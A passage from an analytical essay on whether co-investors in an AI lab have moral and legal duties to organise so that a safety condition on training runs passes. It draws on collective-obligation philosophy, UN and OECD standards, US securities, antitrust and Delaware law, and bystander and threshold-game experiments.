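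Signing is safer than acting alone. On the earlier figures, each yes vote costs 2 and preventing the unsafe run is worth 10. If nobody followed C and D, they would lose 4 by voting yes, but only the trouble of signing if they had signed instead. Once A joins them, the three votes cost 6 in total and secure the benefit of 10. A, C and D are also a minimal winning coalition, so each of them is pivotal and none can use the no-difference defence to get out of the promise.

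The signers should settle in advance any question that could later give one of them a way out, including what evidence triggers the promise. If the trigger were "if the model proves dangerous", they could end up arguing about whether it had been met just when they needed to act. It is easier to check whether the lab has scheduled a run above the stated size before outside testers have cleared its current model. The pledge should also name someone to verify this, preferably a testing organisation that the signers pay jointly and that has no stake in the lab or its rivals. The same organisation could hold the signatures and keep the names secret until they reach the threshold, which would protect C and D if nobody else signed.

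An expiry date keeps signers from having to act on outdated evidence and lets them sell their shares afterwards. It also gives an undecided investor such as B a reason to answer. Before that date, a signer that wants to sell should have to find a buyer who will take over its promise, since the total pledged would otherwise shrink without warning.

Finally, the pledge needs a remedy for defection. If D breaks its word on the day, the condition fails with 48 per cent, and A and C have spent 4 for nothing. A fine could compensate A and C, but it would not help the people at risk. A better remedy would be for each signer to authorise a third party to cast its votes once the pledge takes effect. The signers could also collect more votes than they need. If B signs, the total rises to 85 per cent, and the condition passes even if any one of the four defects. B's vote costs another 2, which may be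 reasonable for that protection. Before they sign, the investors should find out whether the law would treat them as a single shareholder group.

On Collins's view, a pledge with fixed terms may not turn its signers into a collective, because it leaves them nothing to decide together. If the pledge also lets them choose the testers by majority vote, they have a procedure for deciding together and acquire what Collins calls membership duties. Each investor must use its place in the group to help get suitable roles assigned, and then use its own role to help the group succeed.

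### When others refuse

If only B declines to sign, A, C and D still have 59 per cent and can still act together. If C also declines, A and D have only 39 per cent, and A has to work out what duties it still has.

In Lawford-Smith's example, you and two friends come across a broken-down car that only the three of you together could push. Your friends dislike the driver and sit down by the road. Lawford-Smith thinks it cannot be true that you should push alone, to no effect. In her view, you ought to push only if your friends do, or if they show that they are willing to.

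Goodin asked in a 2012 article whether the unwillingness of others excuses us, and Aas reports Goodin's worry that it may excuse us too easily. Aas illustrates the worry with a towing company where nobody cares about the job, does their part, or checks whether the others would do theirs. If each had to act only when the others did, their shared indifference would excuse them all from doing anything about the cars they had agreed to tow.

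According to Aas, Lawford-Smith proposed that when a group has an obligation, each member must either do its part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks this leaves out motivation. He imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who could kill him together but cannot safely conspire. Each guard reasonably thinks the others are decent men who might join an attempt, but none can be sure, and a failed attempt would be disastrous for whoever started it. Some of the guards would in fact lose their nerve. Aas holds that the guards who were ready to act have done all they had to do, while those who would have lost their nerve have not, even though they were all equally uncertain about their colleagues.

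His rule requires each member to be prepared to do its part once it is sufficiently sure that others will do theirs. Suppose A and B both abstain, each doubting the other. A's doubts excuse it if it would have voted yes as soon as B showed interest, but B's doubts don't excuse it if it would have sided with the founders anyway. Pinkert's requirement of modal robustness supports a similar verdict, because B would have abstained even if A had voted yes.

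An investor needs more than goodwill to be ready to act with the others. Aas argues that if you must be willing to do something, you must also be willing to take the only available means to it. If A's investment committee meets once a quarter and nobody else can authorise a vote, A is not ready for a ballot next week, and it ought to change its rules. But an investor can be ready and still be stopped by bad luck. Aas accepts that a soldier can be prepared to fire when ordered even though his gun then jams.

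The membership duties Collins describes may give A a reason to vote yes even after the others have refused. She thinks a citizen should vote for a good candidate despite overwhelming evidence that an evil rival will win, because members of an organised group should use their roles to help it do its duty. The lab is also an organised group, so if its shareholders count as members, A should use its vote to push the lab towards safety whatever B does.

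Shareholders may not count as members, since an investor that can sell its shares tomorrow has a looser tie to the lab than most citizens have to their state. Collins also accepts that other considerations can outweigh a membership duty, so a serious loss to A's clients might justify abstaining. But if A would lose almost nothing by voting, it has good reason to vote anyway. A losing vote also shows B and C that A meant what it said.

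### Taking up the slack

When some people refuse to do their share, the others may have to do more than theirs. Philosophers call this taking up the slack. Suppose the four investors agreed to split the $1 million bill for tests and advice equally, and B then refuses to pay. To cover the bill, A, C and D would each need to pay about $333,000 instead of $250,000.

A, C and D have a reasonable case for refusing to pay more. Each has offered a fair share, and the shortfall is B's fault. If their duties grew whenever somebody defaulted, conscientious investors would pay for unscrupulous ones, and B would learn that defaulting saves money. If C also stopped paying, A and D would each owe $500,000, twice what they had agreed to.

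The people at risk, however, did nothing to cause the shortfall. If A, C and D insist on paying only their fair shares and the tests never take place, those people remain at risk because B refused. A can pursue its complaint against B after the danger has passed. In a comparison Schulz quotes, Schwenkenbecher says that you may be entitled to give less towards a colleague's farewell present if others are not paying their fair share, but that this seems less permissible if your refusal puts someone's life in danger.

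Schulz thinks she has a point, but he doubts that urgent cases should be our model for collective duties. People often have time to argue about who should do what, and they do. Investors in an AI lab could face either kind of case. If a dangerous run starts on Monday, A, C and D should pay the extra $83,000 each and argue with B later. If they are planning audits that begin next year, they can reasonably spend a few months pressing B for its share.

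Even when the need is urgent, the extra sacrifice must be in proportion to the good it would do, so a small fund need not ruin itself to cover for a large one. The willing investors also need the means to replace what B withholds. They can replace its money or staff time, but A cannot cast B's votes, and C and D can make up for B only because they have votes of their own. The condition then takes three votes instead of two, which reduces the total gain from 6 to 4, still much better than nothing. If C and D refused as well, A would have to buy another 23 per cent of the votes to reach a majority alone, which a duty to contribute to a joint effort could hardly demand.

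### How hard to push

A should normally do more than ask once. Lawford-Smith includes persuading and remonstrating among the steps towards forming a group, and Hindriks expects people to try to convince one another. Schwenkenbecher holds that people with a collective obligation may even be permitted to use force to make others comply. This is easiest to accept when someone will die within minutes and helping is safe. A could apply milder pressure by publishing its reasons and naming the investors that declined, or by refusing to invest alongside B in future.

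How far A should go depends on why B refused. If B thinks the danger is slight or the proposed tests are worthless, A owes B its evidence and an answer to B's objections, and could offer to let a tester B trusts settle the matter. Threats would be a mistake at this stage, because they might win B's vote without showing that A is right. If B accepts that the danger is real and merely hopes C and D will deal with it, B has much less reason to complain when A criticises it publicly.

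Lying is harder to justify. Aas discusses German officers who might have had to deceive the secret police before they could plot against Hitler, and he leaves open whether such lies would have been wrong. Co-investors can talk to each other without that danger, so they lack the officers' excuse. Lies would also undermine the pledge, because if A falsely told B that C had signed, no investor could rely on the count of signatures again.

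A can stop pressing B once further effort is unlikely to change B's mind. On Aas's view, A must still be ready to act if B reconsiders. A should also ask again if new test results appear or somebody else buys B's shares.

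## What do investment standards and the law say about investors acting together?

International standards on business and human rights advise small investors to gain influence by working together, so an investor that asks others to help restrain a lab has some official support. But an agreement between investors also has legal consequences, which in the United States can include public filings, duties to other shareholders and antitrust lawsuits.

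### Standards that ask small investors to combine

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies, whatever their size or ownership. Under Principle 19, a company that causes a harm should stop it, and a company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any that remains. If a company is linked to the harm only through a business relationship, what it should do depends on its leverage, how severe the harm is, how crucial the relationship is, and whether ending the relationship would hurt people.

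The commentary on Principle 19 defines leverage as the ability to change the harmful practice. By that definition, A has no leverage over the four-investor lab if the other investors won't act, since its 28 per cent isn't enough to pass the safety condition. But the commentary says that a company without leverage may be able to gain some, for example by offering incentives or collaborating with others. The company should consider ending the relationship only if it cannot increase its leverage. A would therefore have to find out whether B would join it before concluding it could do nothing.

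This is close to a collectivisation duty, but weaker, because collaboration is only one of the commentary's examples. The principles also give each responsibility to a single company. Collins could accept them as they stand, while Schwenkenbecher would probably add a duty that the four investors hold jointly.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar guidelines for multinational companies, and in 2017 it published a paper on how institutional investors should apply them. According to the paper, minority shareholders rarely contribute to a company's harms, but their shares can link them directly to those harms. If so, they should try to influence the company, although the company keeps the main responsibility.

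The paper also bears on the no-difference defence, because an investor's leverage helps determine what it can do, but not whether it should investigate and use the leverage it has. An investor may also consider whether others are already pressing the company on the same issue, to avoid duplicating their work. Under majority rule, C could therefore reasonably do less if A and B were already securing the condition, but not if C merely hoped they were.

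### Norges Bank's stake in POSCO

The best-known test of these standards concerns a shareholding of just 0.9 per cent in POSCO, a South Korean steel company that planned a large plant in the Indian state of Odisha. In October 2012, four campaign groups complained that the project would displace more than 20,000 people. They also complained about two of POSCO's investors: the Dutch pension fund ABP, with its manager APG, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and held the 0.9 per cent stake.

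Countries that adopt the OECD guidelines set up "national contact points" to promote them and handle complaints. In *Complaint regarding POSCO*, Norges Bank Investment Management defended itself against one such complaint by arguing that the guidelines applied to POSCO but not to a minority shareholder, which had no "business relationship" with the company and no direct link to the harm. It also thought Norway's contact point should have waited for South Korea's to consider the complaint against POSCO itself.

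The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2013) rejected this defence. It found two main breaches. The bank had refused to cooperate with the complaint procedure, and it had no strategy for responding to human rights risks at the companies it owned, apart from child labour. The bank disputed that it had refused to cooperate, saying it had attended meetings and presented its work on responsible investment. The contact point did not accept a general presentation as an answer to its 32 written questions.

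Although the bank's holding was small, the contact point replied that leverage is not "a mathematical calculation that automatically equates to the percentage of ownership". The fund was one of the largest in the world and had a reputation as a responsible investor, and many others copied its list of excluded companies. It had also pressed the seed company Monsanto about child labour while holding an even smaller stake in it. The contact point thought the bank could lead or join a coalition of minority shareholders, and recommended that it work with investors such as ABP and APG to support an independent investigation.

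The decision gives only limited support to a duty to combine. The contact point recommended joining other investors, but neither of the breaches it found was a failure to do so. It also did not decide whether the allegations against POSCO were true. It did reject the idea that an investor with less than one per cent can ignore a harm because its vote is too small to matter. That excuse would be even harder to defend for an investor such as D, which holds 11 per cent of a lab.

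### Stewardship codes and guidance on AI

Stewardship codes ask investors to monitor and influence the companies they own. According to the OECD, the 2012 British code committed investors to being willing to act collectively where appropriate. The 2020 edition had a separate principle on collaboration, which the current edition merges with the principles on engagement and escalation, as Linklaters' *New streamlined UK Stewardship Code issued* explains.

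The Financial Reporting Council's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), in force since January 2026, treats collaboration as one possible way for investors to engage with companies. Signatories must describe how they engage, whether alone or with others, and explain their choice. A British fund with shares in a lab could therefore comply without contacting any other investor, if it gave its reasons. Signatories must also report how they respond to risks that diversification cannot remove, and a dangerous AI system might well be one of these. However, the code aims to secure lasting value for clients rather than to protect outsiders.

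In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which helps companies apply its wider guidelines to AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance addresses three groups, the first of which includes investors and suppliers of data, hardware and computing power. Amazon and Google belong to this group both as shareholders in Anthropic and as its suppliers. *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) describes the guidance as voluntary.

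None of these standards legally requires investors to act together. The UN principles state that they create no new obligations in international law, and a contact point can criticise an investor but cannot fine it. Joining the British code is voluntary. The standards still weaken one moral excuse, because when published guidance recommends approaching other investors, an investor can hardly claim that nobody could have expected it to do so.

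### When shareholders become a group

In the United States, Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a registered class of voting shares to disclose the stake. Investors who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares count as a single owner of all their holdings.

Suppose six pension funds each own 2 per cent of a listed lab. None of them has to file anything. If they agree to vote together for a safety condition, they become a group with 12 per cent and normally have five business days to publish their plans and any written agreement on how they will vote. Because the group owns more than 10 per cent, section 16 of the same Act also makes each fund hand over to the lab any profit from buying and selling the lab's shares within six months. A fund that trades often might mind this rule more than the disclosure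 requirement.

Shareholders don't normally form a group just by talking to each other. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, gave its view that shareholders can discuss a company, raise concerns with its management together and jointly submit a non-binding proposal without forming a group, if they do nothing more. But it thought that investors who act in concert could form one without an express agreement.

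A can therefore probably ask the others what they think and send them a draft condition. The conditional pledge is riskier. If the lab were listed, C and D might become a group as soon as they signed, even though their promise depended on others joining, because they would have agreed how to vote 31 per cent of the shares. In that case they could not keep their names secret until the pledge reached its threshold.

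Another rule affects large investors that act alone. Investors that own more than 5 per cent of a company but don't seek to influence control of it can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G, instead of the more demanding Schedule 13D. In February 2025 the SEC's staff published stricter guidance on who qualifies. An investor can still explain its views and how they will affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the short form if it pressures management to adopt a particular policy, for example by making its support for directors conditional on that policy.

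BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly paused meetings with companies after the guidance came out. A threat to vote against a lab's directors unless they accepted outside testing could well count as pressure of this kind. The investor could still make the threat but would then have to use the longer form. Staff guidance also lacks the force of a rule.

These disclosure rules cover shares registered with the SEC, so they mostly don't apply to private labs, although a private company with very many shareholders may have to register too. They also probably don't apply to Amazon's and Google's Class N shares in Anthropic, which carry no vote for directors. Other rules apply to both listed and private labs.

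### Agreements that limit competition

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition. Antitrust is the most serious legal risk for an investor coalition because private parties who win a case can recover three times their losses.

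In *Texas v. BlackRock*, Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The states claim that the three bought large stakes in competing coal producers and used them, together with shared climate commitments, to push the producers to cut output, and that this raised the price of coal. The managers deny it. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage he had to assume the states' factual claims were true, so he did not find that the managers had broken the law.

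The investors in the four-investor lab are in a safer position because they would be imposing a safety condition on one company they partly own, not reducing the output of a whole industry. The risk grows if investors with stakes in rival labs ask all of them to slow down together, although this might also be the most effective form of restraint. It also grows if one of the investors competes with the lab. If Amazon and Google agreed to withhold computing power from Anthropic, Anthropic could call it a boycott and point out that Google sells a rival model.

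A concern for safety is not a complete defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act does not let a profession decide that competition itself is harmful. Investors would do better to argue that independent tests improve the labs' products, which courts can weigh as a benefit to competition. A testing standard that each lab could meet at its own speed would be easier to defend than an agreed limit on training.

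### Control groups in Delaware

Under Delaware law, shareholders who control a company owe duties to it and to the other shareholders, and must not use their control to enrich themselves at the others' expense. Investors who form a control group take on these duties even if none would owe them alone.

In *Sheldon v. Pinto Technology Ventures* (2019), shareholders in a medical device company claimed that several venture capital funds had used their combined majority to issue new shares to themselves cheaply. The funds had signed a voting agreement, but it covered only the choice of certain directors, not votes on the new shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the funds were not a control group. Investors had to be connected in a "legally significant" way, such as by an actual agreement to work towards a shared goal, though it need not be formal or written. Having similar interests and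 having invested together before was not enough.

The statutory definition of a control group dates from 2025 and also requires an agreement or understanding. If A and B agreed to use their 54 per cent jointly, they could meet it. Their legal exposure would depend on how they used their control. A safety condition that treated all shareholders alike would be much easier to defend than a sale of shares to A and B at a low price. Members of a control group can owe damages for disloyalty in that role but, since 2025, not for carelessness alone. A court might look harder at an investor that owned part of a rival lab.

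This rule poses less risk to Anthropic's outside investors, because the founders hold a majority of the general votes. It does not cover an agreement between Amazon and Google to withhold computing power, as long as neither company can vote for directors.

Investors who take control may also have greater responsibilities under the OECD's guidelines. According to the OECD's paper, an investor that takes a larger stake and directs management in a way that leads to harm may count as contributing to that harm. It would then share responsibility for remedying the harm, which a shareholder merely linked to it does not. If A and B insisted on outside testers they knew to be incompetent, and the lab relied on the result to release a dangerous model, they could not defend themselves by saying they were only shareholders.

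### Duties to the investors' own clients

Fund managers invest other people's money, and the law generally requires them to act in those people's interests. Norges Bank said its primary goal as an active owner was to protect the fund's financial interests. If B is a fund and the safety condition would lower the value of its stake, B's clients could ask why it spent their money on protecting strangers.

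B could often answer in financial terms. A serious accident could expose the lab to lawsuits or lead a government to shut it down. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies could lose on most of them if an AI system caused a disaster, so it might benefit from the condition even if its lab shares fell. The OECD cites a 2015 study of seven countries that concluded that ignoring long-term environmental, social and governance issues was a failure of fiduciary duty.

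American courts may be less accommodating. In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a federal judge in Texas ruled in January 2025 that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty to its employees' pension plan by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence the plan's management. He found no breach of the duty of prudence and later awarded no damages. A manager that supported a safety condition for a pension plan would therefore be wise to record how the condition served the plan's members.

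The financial argument fails when the danger falls mainly on outsiders and the clients would profit from the risk. Clients can give their managers a mandate to consider such harms, as the OECD suggests. Venture capital funds can settle this in the partnership agreement with their clients, since Delaware lets partnerships change or remove most of the duties that would otherwise apply. A manager setting up a new fund to invest in AI labs could include a safety clause. If it leaves one out and later says its duty to clients prevents it from acting, it is partly relying on a restriction it helped to create, much like an investor that has sold its votes to the founders.

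| Rule | Legally binding on investors? | What brings it into play | Does it reach private labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and OECD standards | No | A link to harm through a business relationship | Yes |
| UK Stewardship Code | No, investors choose to sign | Signing the code | Yes |
| Section 13(d) group rule | Yes | Acting together with more than 5 per cent of a registered class of voting shares | Mostly not |
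| Antitrust law | Yes | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade, or share purchases that may substantially lessen competition | Yes |
| Delaware control-group rule | Yes | An understanding that gives investors control together | Yes, if the lab is a Delaware company |
| Duties to clients | Yes, though clients can often vary them | Managing other people's money | Yes |

### Groups in law and groups in morality

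Section 13(d), the Sherman Act and the control-group rule treat investors as a group only if there is some kind of agreement or concerted action. If A and B each read the same test report and independently vote for the condition, they have not formed a group under any of these rules, even if each expected the other to do the same. Courts may infer an agreement from circumstances, but similar conduct alone is normally not enough.

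Investors may have a moral duty to organise before they have agreed on anything. Held argued that her subway passengers ought to have acted together even though they had no agreement. A judge who finds no control group decides only that the investors do not owe the duties of a controller. That finding does not settle whether they had a moral duty to organise, because the legal test is only whether they did combine.

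Legal duties start later for a good reason, since it would be unfair to make A disclose B's holdings or pay for B's misconduct when the two had never dealt with each other. A moral duty to contact B avoids this unfairness because it concerns only A's own conduct. A joint duty to impose the condition is more demanding for A, but writers such as Schwenkenbecher recognize it only when the investors can communicate and the burden on each is proportionate.

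Collins's boundary is closer to the law's, since she thinks investors must organise before they can have a duty as a group. But a pledge with fixed terms could make its signers a group in law, because they have agreed how to vote, even though it may not make them a collective in Collins's sense.

### Does legal risk remove the duty?

Most of these rules allow investors to restrain a lab, and their main effect is to add to the cost of doing so. Section 13(d) requires a group to disclose its plans, and Delaware law requires controlling shareholders to treat the others fairly. In the earlier example, a yes vote cost A 2 and preventing the unsafe run was worth 10, so A needed a chance above one in five that B would join. If lawyers and filings raise each investor's cost to 4, A needs a chance above two in five. If they raise it to 6, the two votes together cost 12, which is more than the result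 is worth, and the investors should look for a cheaper method.

The same costs matter much less when the harm is catastrophic. If preventing the run is worth 1,000 and each vote costs 4, a vote is justified when its chance of making the difference is above one in 250. Legal bills would then rarely excuse a large investor, though a ruinous lawsuit might excuse a small fund.

Antitrust law and duties to clients can forbid a particular plan. Under Principle 23 of the United Nations principles, companies should obey the law and, where it conflicts with human rights, look for ways to respect those rights as well. The OECD likewise asks investors to use their influence only as far as domestic law allows. On this approach, a legal obstacle changes what the investors should do, but they should still act unless every useful step is unlawful or too costly.

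Several steps carry relatively little risk. A can publish its reasons for supporting the condition and let the others draw their own conclusions. Investors in a listed lab can jointly submit a non-binding proposal. Those with stakes in rival labs can jointly ask a government to require the same tests of every lab, because American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government. Before acting, they can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan, though an answer may come too late for an urgent case.

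Some philosophers would allow investors to break the law if that were the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Investors who can propose conditions, publish evidence and petition governments will seldom be able to show that it is the only way. A more common failing is probably to mention legal risk without ever asking a lawyer how large it is. On Aas's view of what readiness to act requires, a fund that is unsure whether it may legally call B ought to get legal advice. If the lab is private, the lawyer may well say that the shareholder-group rule does not apply.

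## Do people and investors who share the power to prevent harm use it?

The law usually lets A call B, but A may still not call. Psychologists and economists have studied shared power to prevent harm since the 1960s, and in most of their experiments people act less readily when others could act too. How much this matters to the victims depends on how many people have to act. One bystander is enough to call an ambulance, but passing the safety condition takes more than one investor.

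### When one person is enough

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited 72 New York University students to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each from a separate room. The other voices were recordings. During the discussion, one of the voices began to choke and beg for help, apparently having a seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were also listening. Those who believed others were listening could not find out what those people were doing.

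Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the differences are large. Those who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn about what to do and had never decided against helping.

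Students in the larger groups also said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results showed that it had. An investor may therefore be waiting for the others to act even if it sincerely denies this.

The victim was still almost as likely to get help in the end. If each of five listeners independently has a 31 per cent chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. The main difference for the victim was delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had responded, but nobody in the largest groups had.

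If a rescue took three people, and five listeners each responded 31 per cent of the time, the chance that enough of them would respond is only 18 per cent. If each responded as readily as the lone listeners did, it would be 97 per cent. Reluctance that only delays help when one person is enough could prevent it when several are needed, as in the four-investor lab.

In the experiment in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people gave less to a recipient when others could also give, but the recipient still ended up with more. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) studies cases where a good outcome needs only one person to make a sacrifice. One person alone is more likely than a group to produce that outcome if most people are moral, but the group does better if most are not, because it has more chances of including someone who will act.

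Economists have found a similar reluctance when people divide money. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether generosity in experiments reflects a real concern for fair results. As Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains, a participant deciding alone could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. In another version, two participants decided together, and the stranger got $1 only if both chose the unequal split. About 26 per cent chose selfishly when deciding alone, compared with about 65 per cent when sharing the decision. Each version had only around 20 deciders, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

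In the shared version, either person could guarantee the fair result, so neither could plead powerlessness. Marginal Revolution suggests that people show what they really want once nobody can single them out for condemnation. Each person may instead have left it to the other to be fair. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Publishing each investor's vote might shame an investor that expected to escape blame, but an investor that was relying on the others mainly needs to know that the others are relying on it.

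Dana and colleagues also let some participants avoid learning how their choice would affect the stranger. Many preferred not to know, and fewer behaved fairly. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed this result under stricter anonymity but did not repeat the shared-decision version. An investor might similarly be tempted to leave a worrying test report unread.

### When everyone has to refuse

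In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) made prevention much harder. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each for agreeing to the killing of mice. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. They learned only afterwards that the mice in the experiment were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have died if there had been no experiment.

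Some participants decided alone whether to accept €10 in exchange for the killing of one mouse. Others made the same choice in groups of eight that shared eight mice, and all eight mice were killed if even one member accepted. Group members chose at the same moment without talking, and each member who accepted kept the €10 whatever the others did. Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty-five. At least one member accepted in each of the sixteen groups, so all their mice were killed.

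The rule accounts for most of those deaths. Even if people in groups had been as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, the chance of eight refusals in a row would have been less than 1 per cent. The shift in behaviour only slightly reduced that chance. The lab has a similar problem under a two-thirds rule, because A, B and C must all vote for the safety condition. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, it would pass only about half the time.

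Falk and colleagues explain the shift with a calculation much like A's before the vote. Suppose someone values €10 at 1 and regards the deaths of the eight mice as a loss of *c*. Let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse. Refusing costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of *pc*, so it is worthwhile only when *pc* exceeds 1. If the person thinks *p* is one in four, refusing is worthwhile only if they mind the deaths more than four times as much as losing the €10.

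Consistent with this account, participants took the money more often the less likely they thought they were to be pivotal. To check whether participants had adjusted their guesses afterwards to excuse themselves, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the results of a second experiment, in which participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a children's cancer charity. The observers' guesses were close to the participants', which suggests that self-serving guesses played little part.

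The charity experiment also replicated the main result. When people decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation, 58.3 per cent did. Participants then learned that their group's donation had failed and chose again. The proportion who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone.

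Most group members began far too optimistic about their influence. Given how people actually chose, the chance that seven others would all donate was about 0.2 per cent. Experience partly corrected this error and made people less generous. Similarly, an accurate record of earlier failures may discourage an investor that would otherwise have voted for safety.

A third version let people choose one after another, knowing what those before them had done. About 95 per cent kept their money once somebody before them had destroyed the donation, compared with about a third while it was still intact. On average, first movers estimated a 31 per cent chance that the other seven would all donate. Falk and colleagues suggest that some first movers may have donated in the hope of setting an example, though they did not test this. Only two of the 17 first movers who donated in the first round were in groups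 that completed the donation. In the second round, 77 per cent of first movers took the money, up from 43 per cent in the first.

Not everyone reasoned about consequences. Among group members who thought they had no chance of changing the outcome, about 18 per cent still refused to harm the mice or keep the money. An investor with the same attitude would vote for the safety condition even if it seemed sure to fail.

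The group members could not promise to cooperate on condition that the others did too. Someone who refused the money lost it even when another member had already made the refusal pointless. Under a conditional pledge, A, C and D would not have to vote yes until enough others had signed, so none of them would face this risk. The experiment therefore shows how badly a group can do without a way to coordinate, but it did not test how well investors would do with one.

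### When a group has to reach a target

Games about climate change are closer to the lab's majority vote, because they need several contributors but not necessarily all of them. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the account fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money. Players could see one another's contributions but could not talk.

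An equal share of the target was €20 each, though three players could reach it without the others by giving everything they had. When failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing the money, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten reached it at a 50 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent.

At the two lower risk levels, failure was partly a reasonable choice. Players who gave nothing could expect to keep an average of €36 at a 10 per cent risk and €20 at a 50 per cent risk, while players who paid an equal share kept €20 if the group succeeded. At a 90 per cent risk, players who gave nothing could expect to keep only €4. Half of the groups still failed at that level, although success would have left their members far better off.

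In later experiments, players started with unequal amounts of money, and richer players in the successful groups tended to even out the difference by contributing more. Inequality made coordination harder, while announcing intentions made it easier. These results support sharing the cost of tests and legal advice according to what each of the four investors can afford, and suggest that they should settle the split early.

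The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be with uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it. They found that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation virtually certain even when players didn't know how severe the damage would be, but that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

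Suppose each of ten funds would lose 30 in a disaster, and precautions costing 100 in total would prevent it. If the other nine have paid 90, the last fund can save itself 30 by paying 10. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any amount between 50 and 150. The last fund's 10 then lowers the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points. That is worth 3 to the fund, so it has a selfish reason not to pay, even though its payment would be worth 30 to the ten funds together.

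Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports further experiments that varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around that level. Narrowing the range of estimates of the threshold can therefore help a great deal, even if some uncertainty remains.

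In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and groups did worst when they did not know how likely the different possible thresholds were. Under uncertainty, groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. But under uncertainty they tend to pledge less than they proposed, and then to contribute less than they pledged.

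This is a reason for the co-investors to use votes where they have them. The four know that the safety condition needs more than 50 per cent of the votes, even if they disagree about how much harm an unsafe model could do. If they withheld money or computing power instead, they might not know how much would make the lab delay its training run. An investor could reasonably fear that its sacrifice would fall short, or that it would be unnecessary because the others had already done enough.

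But the climate players were protecting their own money. The people at risk from an unsafe model may mostly be outsiders, so investors who care only about their returns have less reason to cooperate than the players did.

| Setting | Who has to act to prevent the harm | Could participants coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané's seizure | Any one listener | No |
| Dana and colleagues' shared decision | Either of two people | No |
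| Falk and colleagues' mice and donations | All eight group members | No, though in one version they saw earlier choices |
| Milinski and colleagues' climate game | Enough players to raise €120, at least three | They saw contributions but could not talk |
| Four-investor lab, majority rule | A and B, or any three investors | Yes |
| Four-investor lab, two-thirds rule | A, B and C | Yes |

Under either voting rule the investors need one another, so experiments in which groups try to reach a target describe them better than the bystander result does. Being able to talk to one another is a great advantage for the investors.

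### Investors who approach companies together

Experiments in which anonymous students play for €10 are an imperfect guide to how fund managers behave, because fund managers know one another and will meet again. *Active Ownership* (2015), by the economists Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examined 2,152 attempts by one large institutional investor to change the conduct of 613 American listed companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded. On environmental and social matters, the investor succeeded more often when it worked with others.

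*Coordinated Engagements*, a later paper by the same economists, studies campaigns that investors ran through the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported investor network. It covers well over a thousand approaches to companies around the world. In many campaigns, one or more lead investors conducted the talks while others backed them with their names and shareholdings. The economists found this division of labour effective. Investors were more likely to lead if they had a larger stake in the company or came from the same country, and campaigns with a local leader did better.

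This fits the suggestion that the best-placed investor should make the first call. It also shows how an investor such as D can help with little effort, by publicly supporting a campaign that A or B leads. But leaders may volunteer where they already expect to win, so having a leader may contribute less to success than it seems to. Many of these campaigns also asked for policies or disclosures that a company could provide without giving up much revenue, whereas delaying a training run would be far more expensive.

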